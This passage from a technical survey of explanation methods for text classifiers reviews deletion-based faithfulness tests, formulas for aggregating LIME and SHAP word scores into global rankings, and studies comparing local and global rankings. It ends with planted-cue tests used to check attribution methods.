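### One text at a time

Deletion tests still don't measure general reliance. All eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse compare the output for one text with the output for altered copies of that text. In the earlier toy model, "documentary" overrides "slow" but has almost no global influence. If the output is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, highlighting "documentary" in the review of a slow documentary nevertheless has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible result on both measures.

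Researchers usually report an average score over hundreds of texts, but a high average does not necessarily show what the model relies on in general. Suppose that each of 500 reviews depends on a different rare word, and that a method highlights the right word every time. The average comprehensiveness will be excellent, although no word matters in more than one review. The average shows that the method is reliable on these reviews, which is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of "globally faithful" than to the one at issue here.

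Deletion tests can still measure how much a global filter worsens an explanation. When the filter leaves "slow" as the only highlight in that review, comprehensiveness falls from 1 to 0, and sufficiency worsens from 0 to 1 because "slow" alone gets a negative prediction. The tests can't measure the filter's intended benefit, because they don't count a word's effect in other reviews. Measuring that benefit requires deleting the same word from every review that contains it, as a corpus-wide deletion curve does.

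## Adding up word scores over many texts

Anyone who already has LIME or SHAP scores for thousands of reviews can combine each word's scores into one number to get a global ranking. This is called aggregation, and it is attractive because it needs no further runs of the model. But there are several reasonable ways to combine the scores, and they can put quite different words at the top.

Modern classifiers split many words into pieces, so some scores have to be combined within each text. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP scores of a word's pieces, so the word scores have the same total as the piece scores. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores of the pieces when scoring a phrase. Three pieces that score 0.1 each give 0.3 when added and 0.1 when averaged, so the choice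 of method can affect how words rank across the corpus.

### How the formula decides the ranking

LIME comes with its own formula for global importance. Let $W_{ij}$ be the score of word $j$ in text $i$, or zero if the explanation leaves the word out. The importance of the word is

$$I^{\text{LIME}}_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

The square root doesn't change the ranking, so this formula ranks words by the sum of their absolute scores. Dividing that sum by the number of texts would give an estimate of prevalence-weighted influence that uses local scores instead of measured deletion effects.

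Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that the formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that a higher score means a larger effect, even when comparing scores from different texts. But the size of LIME's scores also depends on how many words the explanation contains and on the output it approximates, so 0.2 in a short sentence may not mean the same as 0.2 in a long review. The second is that words have more effect if they occur more often, which raises "the" and "and" in the ranking however small their scores are. Using absolute values makes this worse, because random scores for "the", such as +0.02 and −0.02, add up instead of roughly cancelling.

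Their first alternative divides the sum by the number of texts in which the word has a score:

$$I^{\text{avg}}_j=\frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\#\{i: W_{ij}\neq 0\}}$$

Averaging removes the advantage of common words but assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. The average also excludes explanations that leave the word out. If LIME shows only ten words per text and a word is listed for two of 100 texts, the word gets the average of those two scores, and the other 98 texts don't lower it.

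Their other alternative gives less weight to words whose scores are spread over several classes. It first calculates the share of a word's importance that belongs to each class $c$, where $S_c$ is the set of texts that the model assigns to that class, and then the entropy of those shares:

$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_{c'}}|W_{ij}|}},\qquad H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$$

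Entropy is zero if all the importance falls in one class and highest if it is equal in all of them. The final score is

$$I^{H}_j=\Bigl(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\Bigr)\,I^{\text{LIME}}_j$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. A word that occurs once has an entropy of zero, but its low sum keeps it from rising to the top.

Suppose an analyst has LIME scores for 1,000 newsgroup posts that a model has labelled as being about space or hockey. With these invented figures, each formula puts a different word first:

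| Word | Posts with a score | Sum in space posts | Sum in hockey posts | LIME importance | Average | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 9 | 9 | 4.24 | 0.02 | 0 |
| launch | 60 | 9 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| orbit | 40 | 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.20 | 2.83 |
| castle | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The entropy-weighted formula seems to do best here, but it ranks "launch" too low. Space posts account for 90% of the word's total score, but taking the square root reduces that share to 75%. As a result, "launch" ranks below "castle", which occurs in a single post.

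The entropy-weighted formula also assumes that an important word points to one class. This works for finding words that distinguish texts about space from texts about hockey. But in sentiment analysis, "not" and "but" may affect positive and negative predictions equally, and the formula would then put them at the bottom of the ranking. A global filter based on that ranking would hide both words from every explanation.

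### Choosing which explanations to show

LIME also uses its importance scores to choose a few explanations for people to read, a procedure called submodular pick. The aim is to choose a set $V$ of texts, no larger than the reader has time for, whose explanations cover as much importance as possible:

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{some text } i\in V \text{ has } |W_{ij}|>0\bigr]\; I_j$$

Each word counts only once, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. Finding the best set of texts is NP-hard, but repeatedly adding the text that increases coverage most guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

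In an example with three posts that uses the importance scores from the table, LIME highlights "the" and "launch" in the first post, "the" and "orbit" in the second, and "orbit" and "castle" in the third. The procedure starts with the first post, whose highlighted words total 7.40. The second post has the next highest total, 7.07, but would add only 2.83 because "the" is already counted. The procedure therefore picks the third post next, which adds 3.54.

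This is a sensible way to avoid repetition, but a good choice of texts depends on good importance scores, and here the highest-scoring word is "the". Van der Linden and colleagues note that the original evaluation compared the procedure only with a random choice of texts. People made better decisions with the selected examples, for instance when choosing between two models, but that doesn't establish that the examples were representative of the model's behaviour.

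### Deleting words in order of global importance

To compare the formulas, van der Linden and colleagues adapted the area over the perturbation curve by deleting words in the order of the global ranking instead of their local scores. A post containing "the", "orbit" and "castle" loses "the" first under LIME's formula and "castle" first under the average. If $x_i^{(k)}$ is text $i$ without its $k$ highest-ranked words, and $f$ is the probability of the label that the model originally predicted, the measure is

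$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i)-f(x_i^{(k)})\bigr]$$

They plotted it against $K$. A good ranking should produce a high curve with a steep start, because the first deletions should have the largest effect.

Van der Linden and colleagues tested two models that were ordinary for 2019. The first, an LSTM, judged the sentiment of sentences with 85% accuracy, using a dataset of 1,000 sentences each from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The second was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words. It sorted the roughly 20,000 posts of the 20 Newsgroups collection into 20 topics with about 75% accuracy. The researchers deleted up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post, and compared the results with those of random deletions, averaged over five runs.

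LIME's own formula did only slightly better than random deletion on both tasks, and its curve was no steeper at the start. The alternatives did clearly better. The average was slightly ahead on sentiment, while the entropy-weighted formula had a larger lead on newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. With 20 topics, a word that matters greatly for one topic can have low scores in posts about the others, which pull down its average.

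The top ten words for eight of the newsgroups followed the same pattern. LIME's formula picked some common words and punctuation marks for several topics. The average picked more meaningful words, but they formed clear groups for only a minority of the topics. The entropy-weighted formula produced clear groups for most topics. This evidence is weaker than the curves because the entropy-weighted formula gives higher scores to words that belong to one topic.

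Van der Linden and colleagues tested the rankings on the same texts they used to build them, which probably helped the average. If a word occurs in only one text, its average is its LIME score in that text, so deleting it there tests a local explanation rather than a global one. Many words occur only once in a few thousand short sentences. They could have avoided this problem by building the rankings on half of the texts and testing them on the other half.

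### Separating anchors from background words

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld address the trade-off between sums and averages by modelling the noise. They work with anchors, the words that keep a prediction stable when a language model replaces the rest of the text. Let $A^+(w)$ be the number of times word $w$ is an anchor in texts of a given class, and $A^-(w)$ the number of times it occurs there without being one. A sum ranks words by $A^+$, and an average ranks them by $A^+/(A^++A^-)$.

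Mor and colleagues imagine that a random process writes each text. Words that aren't anchors come from a background distribution $p$. An anchor comes from a separate distribution $q$ with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise it is a mistake and comes from the background too. They then look for the $p$ and $q$ that make the actual texts most likely, and rank words by $q$. The solution is

$$\tilde q(w)=\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\Bigl(\frac1\alpha-1\Bigr)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

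A word gets credit for its share of the anchors and loses some credit for its share of the other words. Mor and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which treats half of all anchors as mistakes.

Suppose one class has 1,000 anchors and 20,000 other words. "The" occurs 2,000 times, 30 of them as an anchor; "great" occurs 200 times, 100 of them as an anchor; and "castle" occurs once, as an anchor. A sum ranks "the" well above "castle", and an average ranks "castle" above "great". The model gives "great" a score of 2 × 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.195, "castle" 0.002 and "the" −0.0385. (A final smoothing step removes negative values without changing the order.) "The" ranks last because it is an anchor less often than expected for such a common word.

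Mor and colleagues tested the formula on two sets of tweets, one about the coronavirus and one about the film *The Social Dilemma*, and on Amazon reviews of toys and of home and kitchen products. The tweets had sentiment labels, and the task for the reviews was to detect spam. They used only texts of up to 200 characters because longer ones gave fewer anchors. Their main results are for DeBERTa, a language model from 2020, but BERT and logistic regression gave similar results.

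They also wanted to make the calculation faster. Running the published Anchor program on 10,000 texts took almost two days, and more than an hour even after they optimised the code. Their method therefore updates a list of the top 20 words as it works through the texts, and skips any word that can no longer reach the list. It also tests each possible anchor less strictly, because errors in single texts matter less in a total. Together, these changes made the calculation up to 30 times faster, with little loss on a deletion test. The faster version usually found about 80% of the same words.

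One of the changes makes it easier for a word to count as an anchor if it has often been one before. This saves time, but it also lets early results influence later ones, and it reduced quality more than any other change tested individually.

The word lists for the product reviews show the biases already described. The sum ranks "it" and "the" near the top, and the average ranks rare words such as "castle" and "lavender" there. In the coronavirus tweets, the sum ranks "corona" and "co" among the top 20 words for the positive class, while the probabilistic model ranks both around 750th.

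Choosing the lists that look most sensible would mean judging them by plausibility, and a common word may really influence a model. The probabilistic model's own list for genuine toy reviews starts with "not" and "but", and also includes "it" and "would". Readers can't tell from the lists which of these words affect the model and which are left-over noise.

### Why the average won one test and lost the other

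Mor and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which reversed part of the earlier result. The average did worst of the main formulas. The sum and the entropy-weighted formula came close to the probabilistic model, whose curve was steepest at the start.

The two tests delete different words. Van der Linden and colleagues removed each text's $k$ highest-ranked words, so every text changed. Mor and colleagues made one list of 20 words per class and removed only those, so texts containing none of them stayed the same. If 1,000 reviews each depend on a different rare word, and the average ranks all 1,000 words at the top, the first test removes the decisive word from every review and the ranking scores very well. The second test, with a list of 20 words, changes only 20 reviews.

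This probably explains most of the reversal, although the studies also used different models, texts and local scores. Both results are useful because the tests measure different things. The list test measures how much of the model's behaviour a short list of words accounts for, so it favours common words, as prevalence-weighted influence does. The test on every text is closer to measuring how well the ranking identifies the words that matter most in a given review. This is more relevant to a global filter, which looks up the words of one review in a table, provided that the table comes from other reviews.

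Mor and colleagues also tried adding words instead of deleting them. They wrote short sentences containing one of the model's top ten words and attached each sentence to every text with the opposite label. They then repeated the test after taking the word out or replacing it with a less influential one:

| Added sentence | Drop in accuracy with the top word | Drop after the change |
|---|---|---|
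| It is just a **small** (usual) item. | 60% | 8% |
| This store contained **classic** (board) games. | 52% | 0% |
| People should **support** (back) others more. | 62% | 1% |
| I bought **hand** (no word) sanitizers. | 44% | 2% |

The figures in each pair are drops in accuracy, as the column heading and the text make clear, although the caption of the original table calls them accuracy before and after the change. Across all eight sentences, accuracy dropped by 32% to 62% with the top word and by at most 8% without it.

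This is good evidence that the words strongly affect the model's predictions, and the test leaves no gaps in the original text. The contrast between "support" and "back" is especially convincing, because the meaning hardly changes. But Mor and colleagues wrote the sentences and chose the replacements by hand, and they didn't run the same test on words from the other formulas, so the test can't show that their ranking is better than a sum. The texts were also short, so one extra sentence was a large part of the input. And a word that can change a prediction when added may still be too rare to explain many of the model's ordinary predictions.

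### Rankings for each class or group

A single ranking can hide the fact that a model uses different words for different classes or kinds of text. Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, address this with T-EBAnO, a tool that scores groups of words. It groups the words of a text by their representations inside the model, deletes each group in turn, and keeps the most influential one. Every word in that group receives the group's full score. The tool then adds up a word's scores over all texts with the same predicted class and divides by the number of those texts, which gives the Global Absolute Influence (GAI). The Global Relative Influence (GRI) subtracts the word's average influence on the other classes:

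$$\text{GRI}(c,w)=\max\Bigl[0,\ \text{GAI}(c,w)-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}\text{GAI}(c',w)\Bigr]$$

where $C$ is the number of classes.

For a BERT model and 400 IMDB reviews, the most influential words for the positive class were "film" (0.60) and "movie" (0.48), well ahead of "good" (0.21). Both also scored highly for the negative class. Subtracting those scores still leaves "film" first with 0.35, ahead of "great" (0.17), "good" (0.12) and "movie" (0.11). The paper's text swaps the figures for "film" and "movie" after subtraction.

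Ventura and colleagues conclude that the model uses such words in combination with others. Another explanation is that T-EBAnO can't separate a word from its group. If "film" often falls into the same group as "great", it gets full credit each time, even if deleting "film" alone would change nothing. A word also gets credit again each time it is repeated within the group, which favours words that reviewers use several times.

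GAM, from Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, gives up on a single ranking and sorts the explanations into groups. It converts each explanation's scores into shares of their absolute total. It then measures how far apart two explanations $\sigma$ and $\pi$ are by the pairs of features that they rank in opposite orders:

$$d(\sigma,\pi)=\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in opposite orders in } \sigma \text{ and } \pi\bigr]$$

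The weight $w_i$ is the product of feature $i$'s shares in the two explanations, so disagreements about minor features have little effect. A clustering algorithm then groups the explanations and picks the most central one in each group to represent it.

In an artificial dataset, feature A determined the class in half of the cases and feature B in the other half. GAM found two groups, of 953 and 1,047 cases. A had a 93% share in the explanation for one group, and B had a 95% share in the explanation for the other. A single average would have rated the features about equally and hidden that each prediction depended on only one of them. A global filter misses the same kind of structure in the model that relies on "scary" for horror films and "funny" for comedies.

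The groups depend on the local method, however. Those figures came from LIME, whereas with Integrated Gradients the groups for the same kind of data had 610 and 1,390 members. GAM also assumes that every explanation scores every feature. That is true of the mushroom, flower and credit data that Ibrahim and colleagues tested it on, but a review contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary. If two reviews have no words in common, their word rankings can't conflict, even if the model treats the reviews quite differently.

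For text, it is easier to choose the groups in advance. Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023), in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, rank words separately for Yelp reviews of restaurants, hotels and beauty businesses. They argue that a corpus-wide list is of limited use because each top word appears in only a small percentage of texts and contributes little to the model's overall performance. They think someone might need to read at least the top 100 words to cover a good part of the data.

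In the EMMM study, Yuan, Li and colleagues directly compared a single word ranking for a whole dataset with separate rankings for different kinds of message, such as those giving a destination or stating a budget. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a customer's messages in hotel and travel conversations. They then scored the words with a method related to SHAP and built both types of ranking with each of two formulas, one of them based on the formula from Mor and colleagues. In every combination of dataset, class and formula, deleting the top words in the separate rankings lowered the model's confidence more than deleting the top words in the single ranking.

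This supports comparing a text with similar ones before deciding which of its words to show. But some of the gain may come from vocabulary, because a list drawn from similar messages is more likely to contain words that occur in the message being explained. Yuan and colleagues give a similar reason for the lower scores on messages that the model attributed to people. They say human language varies more, so those messages contained fewer of the top 20 words. Dividing the drop in confidence by the number of words actually deleted would help separate the two effects.

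No published study appears to have compared these formulas on a large language model from 2026. The formulas would also have to be adapted for a model that writes free text, because such a model has no fixed set of classes to add up the scores over.

### Can deletion validate a ranking built from deletions?

Rankings can also differ because the local scores come from different methods. Jalali and colleagues reproduce two top-ten lists of words that a model associated with bad reviews. The lists have six words in common, and "mediocre" is first in one and tenth in the other. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026) compared global rankings from SHAP and LIME for a credit-risk model, using 100 test cases. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's first feature was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

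A deletion curve is a useful but limited way to evaluate a word ranking. Jalali and colleagues consider this kind of test more useful for comparing rankings than for judging one alone, because it is hard to know how large a drop a good ranking should cause. A more basic worry is that the test removes words, just as LIME and SHAP do.

Zhou and Shah (2022) show in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that if the test of an explanation is whether deleting its top word changes the prediction, no method can beat one that scores each word by how much deleting it changes the prediction. They also argue that any measure of explanation quality can be turned into a method by searching for the explanation that does best on it.

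The same reasoning applies to a whole corpus. In the list test, deleting the first word $w$ lowers the average output by

$$\frac{n_w}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{x\ni w}\Delta_w(x)$$

where the $n$ texts all belong to the class in question. Apart from the sign, this is the word's prevalence-weighted influence within that class. A ranking built directly from that quantity must therefore win the first step of the curve. If deletion effects are what "relying on a word" means, then a good curve is evidence that the ranking is right. Someone who rejects that definition has no reason to be persuaded by the curve.

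The test is still informative, because a ranking built from deletions can fail it. LIME's importance formula barely beat random deletion, even though all its input scores came from deleting words. Anchor scores are somewhat more independent of the test, since they come from replacing words rather than deleting them.

Measuring deletion effects directly takes far fewer model runs than estimating them from new LIME scores. With 10,000 texts of 20 distinct words each, deleting each word once takes about 210,000 runs, including one for each full text. LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies per text takes 50 million. An analyst who already has LIME scores can reuse them.

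The best reason to use LIME or SHAP anyway is that many reviews repeat their verdict, as in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Deleting any one of these adjectives may change little, but methods that also delete several words at once can give credit to all three. Zhou and Shah compared methods on film-review sentences with RoBERTa, scoring them by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. LIME scored 0.649 and SHAP 0.578, against 0.469 for deleting one word at a time. Their own search for the best possible explanation scored 0.720. A global ranking based only on single deletions may therefore underrate words that can matter a good deal together.

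A fair test of an aggregated ranking would build the ranking on one set of texts, measure the curve on another, and compare the result with those from direct deletion and random words. It should also include a type of change to the text that was not used to produce the scores, such as adding a sentence.

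## Local and global rankings compared on the same inputs

No published study tests the global filter itself, so the closest evidence comes from studies that apply a local and a global ranking to the same predictions. If a global score doesn't reliably show which words matter in a particular text, there is little reason to filter by it.

### Features inside a language model

The most detailed comparison, from October 2026, concerns a model's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed studied GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, as it processed one-sentence film reviews.

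Each layer of GPT-2 represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a single number in that list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large stock:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, $a_i$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant. Most activations are zero for any given token, and a feature is active when its activation is above zero. The autoencoder in this study has 32,768 features for layer 7 of the model.

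These features are not words. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether the 20 features with the largest global scores simply detected words from a list of sentiment terms. The average correlation between a feature's activation and the presence of such a word was only 0.06 in absolute value.

SHAP needs an output to explain, so the researchers trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a review's sentiment from the features active at its last token. The linear probe was 76% accurate, and the small neural network was 74% accurate. A feature's local score is its SHAP value for one sentence. Its global score is the average of its signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences.

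The researchers measured a feature's true effect by ablation. They set its activation to zero, rebuilt $h$ from the remaining features, let GPT-2 finish its calculation, and measured the change in the gap between the model's raw scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. Because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce $h$ perfectly, they compared each result with a run in which they rebuilt $h$ from all the features. This test deletes a feature inside the model and leaves the sentence intact, but the altered internal state may still be unlike any that the model normally produces.

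### The test on 100 sentences

For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed took the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, ignoring signs. They ablated every feature in the combined set and calculated rank correlations between the scores and the effects. Importance compares the size of the scores with the size of the effects. Direction uses the signed values, to see whether a positive score goes with a push towards "wonderful". The averages over the 100 sentences were:

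| Probe | Features compared | Importance, local | Importance, global | Direction, local | Direction, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all candidates | +0.41 | −0.27 | +0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear | active only | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural | all candidates | +0.35 | −0.22 | +0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural | active only | +0.08 | +0.37 | +0.09 | −0.44 |

With all candidates included, local scores were a better guide to importance than global scores in every one of the 100 sentences, for both probes. But this comparison unfairly favors local scores. A feature with a large global score can be inactive in a particular sentence, and setting an activation of zero to zero changes nothing. Local scores largely avoid this problem because they depend on the sentence's own activations.

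*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows how much a feature's effect can depend on its activity. It examines GPT-2 features that respond to particular names, in sentences where the model has to supply the name of the indirect object. Ablating one of these features lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 on the model's raw score scale when the answer was the name the feature responds to. On other sentences, ablation had almost no effect.

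Inactive features can even make a good global ranking look worse than useless. Suppose a sentence has four candidates:

| Feature | Global score | Active in this sentence | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | no | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | no | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | yes | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | yes | 0.1 |

The rank correlation between global score and effect across all four features is −0.74, but the global ranking orders the two active features correctly.

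When Xie and Al-Moubayed kept only active features, local scores lost their advantage in importance. Global scores did slightly better for the linear probe, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066). They did clearly better for the neural probe, where local scores came out ahead in only 27 of the 100 sentences.

The active-only comparison is the relevant one for word explanations because a global filter looks up scores only for words that occur in the review. For the features that were present, global scores indicated importance at least as well as local scores did.

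Local scores still carry some information beyond how strongly each feature activates. When the researchers controlled for activation strength instead of dropping inactive features, local scores correlated with importance at +0.18 for the linear probe and +0.15 for the neural one.

Two differences between what SHAP and ablation measure also add error to all these correlations. First, SHAP explains the probe, while ablation measures GPT-2's response. The SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so a poor match there shows that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. Second, the SHAP scores describe only the last token, while the ablations removed the feature at every token. Neither problem arises when explaining a text classifier directly, so the correlations may understate how well both rankings would do in that case.

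### Why the global scores got the direction wrong

Local scores kept their advantage in predicting direction even among active features. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction that the local scores contain. That is true of their average, but the reason is specific to how they calculated it. For the linear probe, the local score of feature $j$ in sentence $x$ and its global score are

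$$\phi_j(x)=w_j\,\bigl(a_j(x)-\mu_j\bigr),\qquad \Phi_j=w_j\,\bigl(\bar a_j-\mu_j\bigr)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\mu_j$ is the feature's average activation in 100 background sentences, and $\bar a_j$ is its average in the 2,000 sentences being scored. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so with enough sentences every global score would cancel to zero, as signed SHAP scores for words do. The sign of a global score therefore depends on whether the feature happened to be more active in one sample than in the other.

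The sizes of the global scores are less arbitrary, because features with large weights and variable activations tend to have larger sampling errors. This may be why the scores still ranked importance fairly well. Averaging the absolute SHAP values, as most of the aggregation formulas for words do, would have measured global importance better.

The weights of a linear probe, a different global score, did predict the direction of a feature's effect. In a separate test, the researchers increased each of 116 features in turn and averaged the effect on GPT-2 over many sentences. The probe's weights had a correlation of +0.41 with the direction of the effect, against −0.05 for the averaged SHAP scores. The finding about direction is a good reason to avoid signed SHAP averages, but a weak argument against global scores in general.

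### Sentences with a known change

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral ones. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions.

They then tested whether SHAP scores could distinguish features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen ones. For insertions, a changed feature outranked a random one 79% of the time with either local or global scores. For deletions, the figures were 52% and 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

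Local scores correlated more strongly than global ones with each feature's share of the edit's effect (0.54 versus 0.46 after insertions, and 0.25 versus 0.16 after deletions). Knowing the particular sentence appears to help somewhat, although no separate correlations are given for active features.

### Older comparisons between words

For words, the closest comparisons are older and less complete. *Local vs. Global Interpretations for NLP* (Shakeel, 2020) compared LIME with WordsWorth scores on a convolutional network trained on IMDB film reviews. A WordsWorth score comes from running the model on a single word, which Shakeel placed at each possible position in the input. The scores form a global list that doesn't depend on any particular review. Shakeel argues that they are a good substitute for the effect of deleting a word and give valid insights into the model, but describes the study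 as work in progress that needs further tests.

Scoring a word on its own leaves out its context. In the earlier "not bad" example, "bad" would get a negative score, although it supports the positive prediction in the full phrase. A one-word input is also very different from the full reviews in the training data.

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared the most important words according to different methods and models, using Yelp reviews, sentences from film reviews, and a set of genuine and fake hotel reviews. It measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words in both. Two lists of ten words that share five score 5/15, or 0.33.

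One of their models, a linear support vector machine (SVM), has a single weight for each word in its vocabulary. To explain a review, Lai and colleagues listed the words in it with the largest weights, ignoring signs. This is a global ranking restricted to the words present, which makes their comparison with LIME useful here. For a review of a burrito restaurant, the two lists of ten were:

| SVM weights | LIME on the same SVM |
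|---|---|
| sauce, seating, park, prepared, even, always, can, fresh, quick, favorite | the, dinner, be, quick, and, even, you, always, fresh, favorite |

The local and global rankings share five words. They can differ even though a linear model gives each word the same weight in every input. "The" occurs four times in the review, and LIME's default version deletes all the occurrences together. If the SVM counts repeated words, their combined effect can be large even though the weight of "the" is small. Noise in LIME may account for other differences.

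XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, also gives each word a global score based on how much splitting on that word improved the trees in training. For the burrito review, nine of the top ten words by this score were also in LIME's top ten. One review isn't enough to tell which of these results is typical, but it shows that agreement can differ greatly between models.

Across the three tasks, lists from different methods for the same model usually shared more words than random lists would. Agreement was generally lowest for the neural models and usually lower in longer texts. Lai and colleagues had expected the methods to agree more on the top few words, but found no consistent pattern. The important words varied more from text to text for the LSTM and BERT than for the SVM and XGBoost. Keeping only the highlighted words that appear on a short list of globally influential words would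 therefore remove more highlights for the neural models.

Different models can also reach the same label through different words. On Yelp reviews, the ten words with the highest built-in scores had a similarity of 0.76 between two versions of the SVM, but only 0.18, or about three shared words in ten, between the standard SVM and BERT. BERT's built-in scores were its attention weights, so some of that gap comes from the scoring method. Even so, it would be risky to use one model's global ranking to filter another model's explanations.

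Newer studies still find disagreement between local methods. *PLEX* (2025) introduces a method for explaining classifiers based on large language models. In an emotion-detection task, this method and LIME chose the same top word for nearly 80% of sentences. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. It rose again for longer lists, partly because two long lists drawn from a short sentence must share many words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on two BERT-based classifiers and found that the method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased towards particular words or positions. Such a bias could produce a stable global ranking for the wrong reason, because the method would favour the same words in every text.

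### A global weight for every word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, combined local and global information by changing the model. Their classifiers represent a text as

$$c=\sum_i h_i\,\alpha_i\,s_{x_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the model's representation of word $i$ in context and $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight. The extra term $s_{x_i}$ is a learned score for the word that is the same in every text. They trained five kinds of network, including an LSTM and BERT, with and without this term.

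The researchers ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient and removed them in order until the predicted label changed. This took an average of 32% or 41% of the words without the global term, depending on the type of attention, and 17% or 21% with the simplest version of the term. But when they ranked words by attention alone, removing just the top word changed the label less often with the term than without it. The rate fell from 8.4% to 7.3% of texts with one type of attention and from 5.4% to 4.3% with the other.

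The global term changes the model's predictions as well as its explanations, so these results don't show that filtering the original model's explanations would help. The new models may need fewer deletions because they depend on fewer words. Other methods, including Integrated Gradients, also did better on the new models in most cases, which supports that interpretation. G-LIME, from Li and colleagues, is closer to filtering because it leaves the model unchanged.

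### Implications for the filter

The results for active features give the filter some support, because it uses global scores only to choose words and leaves their local scores unchanged. In GPT-2, global scores ranked importance at least as well as local ones, while local scores were better than the averaged SHAP values for direction. If words behave like those features, the filter uses each kind of score for a suitable purpose.

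However, the correlations of +0.29 and +0.37 are modest, so many features with low global scores must still have had relatively large effects in particular sentences. A threshold would hide some of them, and a reliable global ranking wouldn't remove this risk. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which studies models that predict students' performance, reports global rankings that were stable and passed a deletion test. It still treats its explanations for individual students as hypotheses, because it had not tested those separately.

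Xie and Al-Moubayed's measurements would already allow the equal-length comparison suggested earlier, with active features in place of words.

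## Tests with planted cues and known shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the example of a BERT model that labels a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". The gradient norm gives that word the highest score in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model reacts to famous names can't tell which method to believe, because nobody knows what the model did with "eastwood". One solution is to plant a word whose role is certain and see which methods find it.

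### A cue with a known answer

The researchers start with an ordinary dataset of labelled texts. They copy a random selection of the texts, insert an invented token such as "#0" or "#1" at a random place in each copy, and set the label to match the token, regardless of the text's content. The copies enlarge the dataset by 20%, so a model trained on the mixture has to learn both ordinary sentiment and the planted rule.

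Before grading any explanations, the researchers check that the model uses the planted cue. On a test set where every text contains the cue, the model must be right almost every time, and a second model trained only on the original data must do no better than chance. The second check makes sure that other words in those texts don't reveal the label. Across nine combinations of dataset and cue, models trained with planted examples scored at least 99.7%, and models trained without them scored 50%.

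The remaining question is whether an attribution method puts the cue at the top of its ranking. If the cue consists of $k$ tokens, the method's precision on a set of texts $D$ is

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

where $\text{top}_k(x)$ contains the $k$ tokens with the highest scores.

Deletion tests have no known correct answer to check against, and they can miss a cue the model uses. Suppose "#1" means "positive" and the researchers insert it into a glowing review. Deleting it leaves a glowing review, so the prediction stays positive and the test counts the cue as unimportant. With a planted cue, the evidence that the model uses it comes from accuracy over a whole test set, not from deleting a word from one text. Because the praise in the glowing review might matter too, the researchers repeated the experiment with cues that always contradicted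 the original label, and the results were very similar. Sarpong and Commey recommend the design because it provides a controlled answer about the model, which human highlights can't do.

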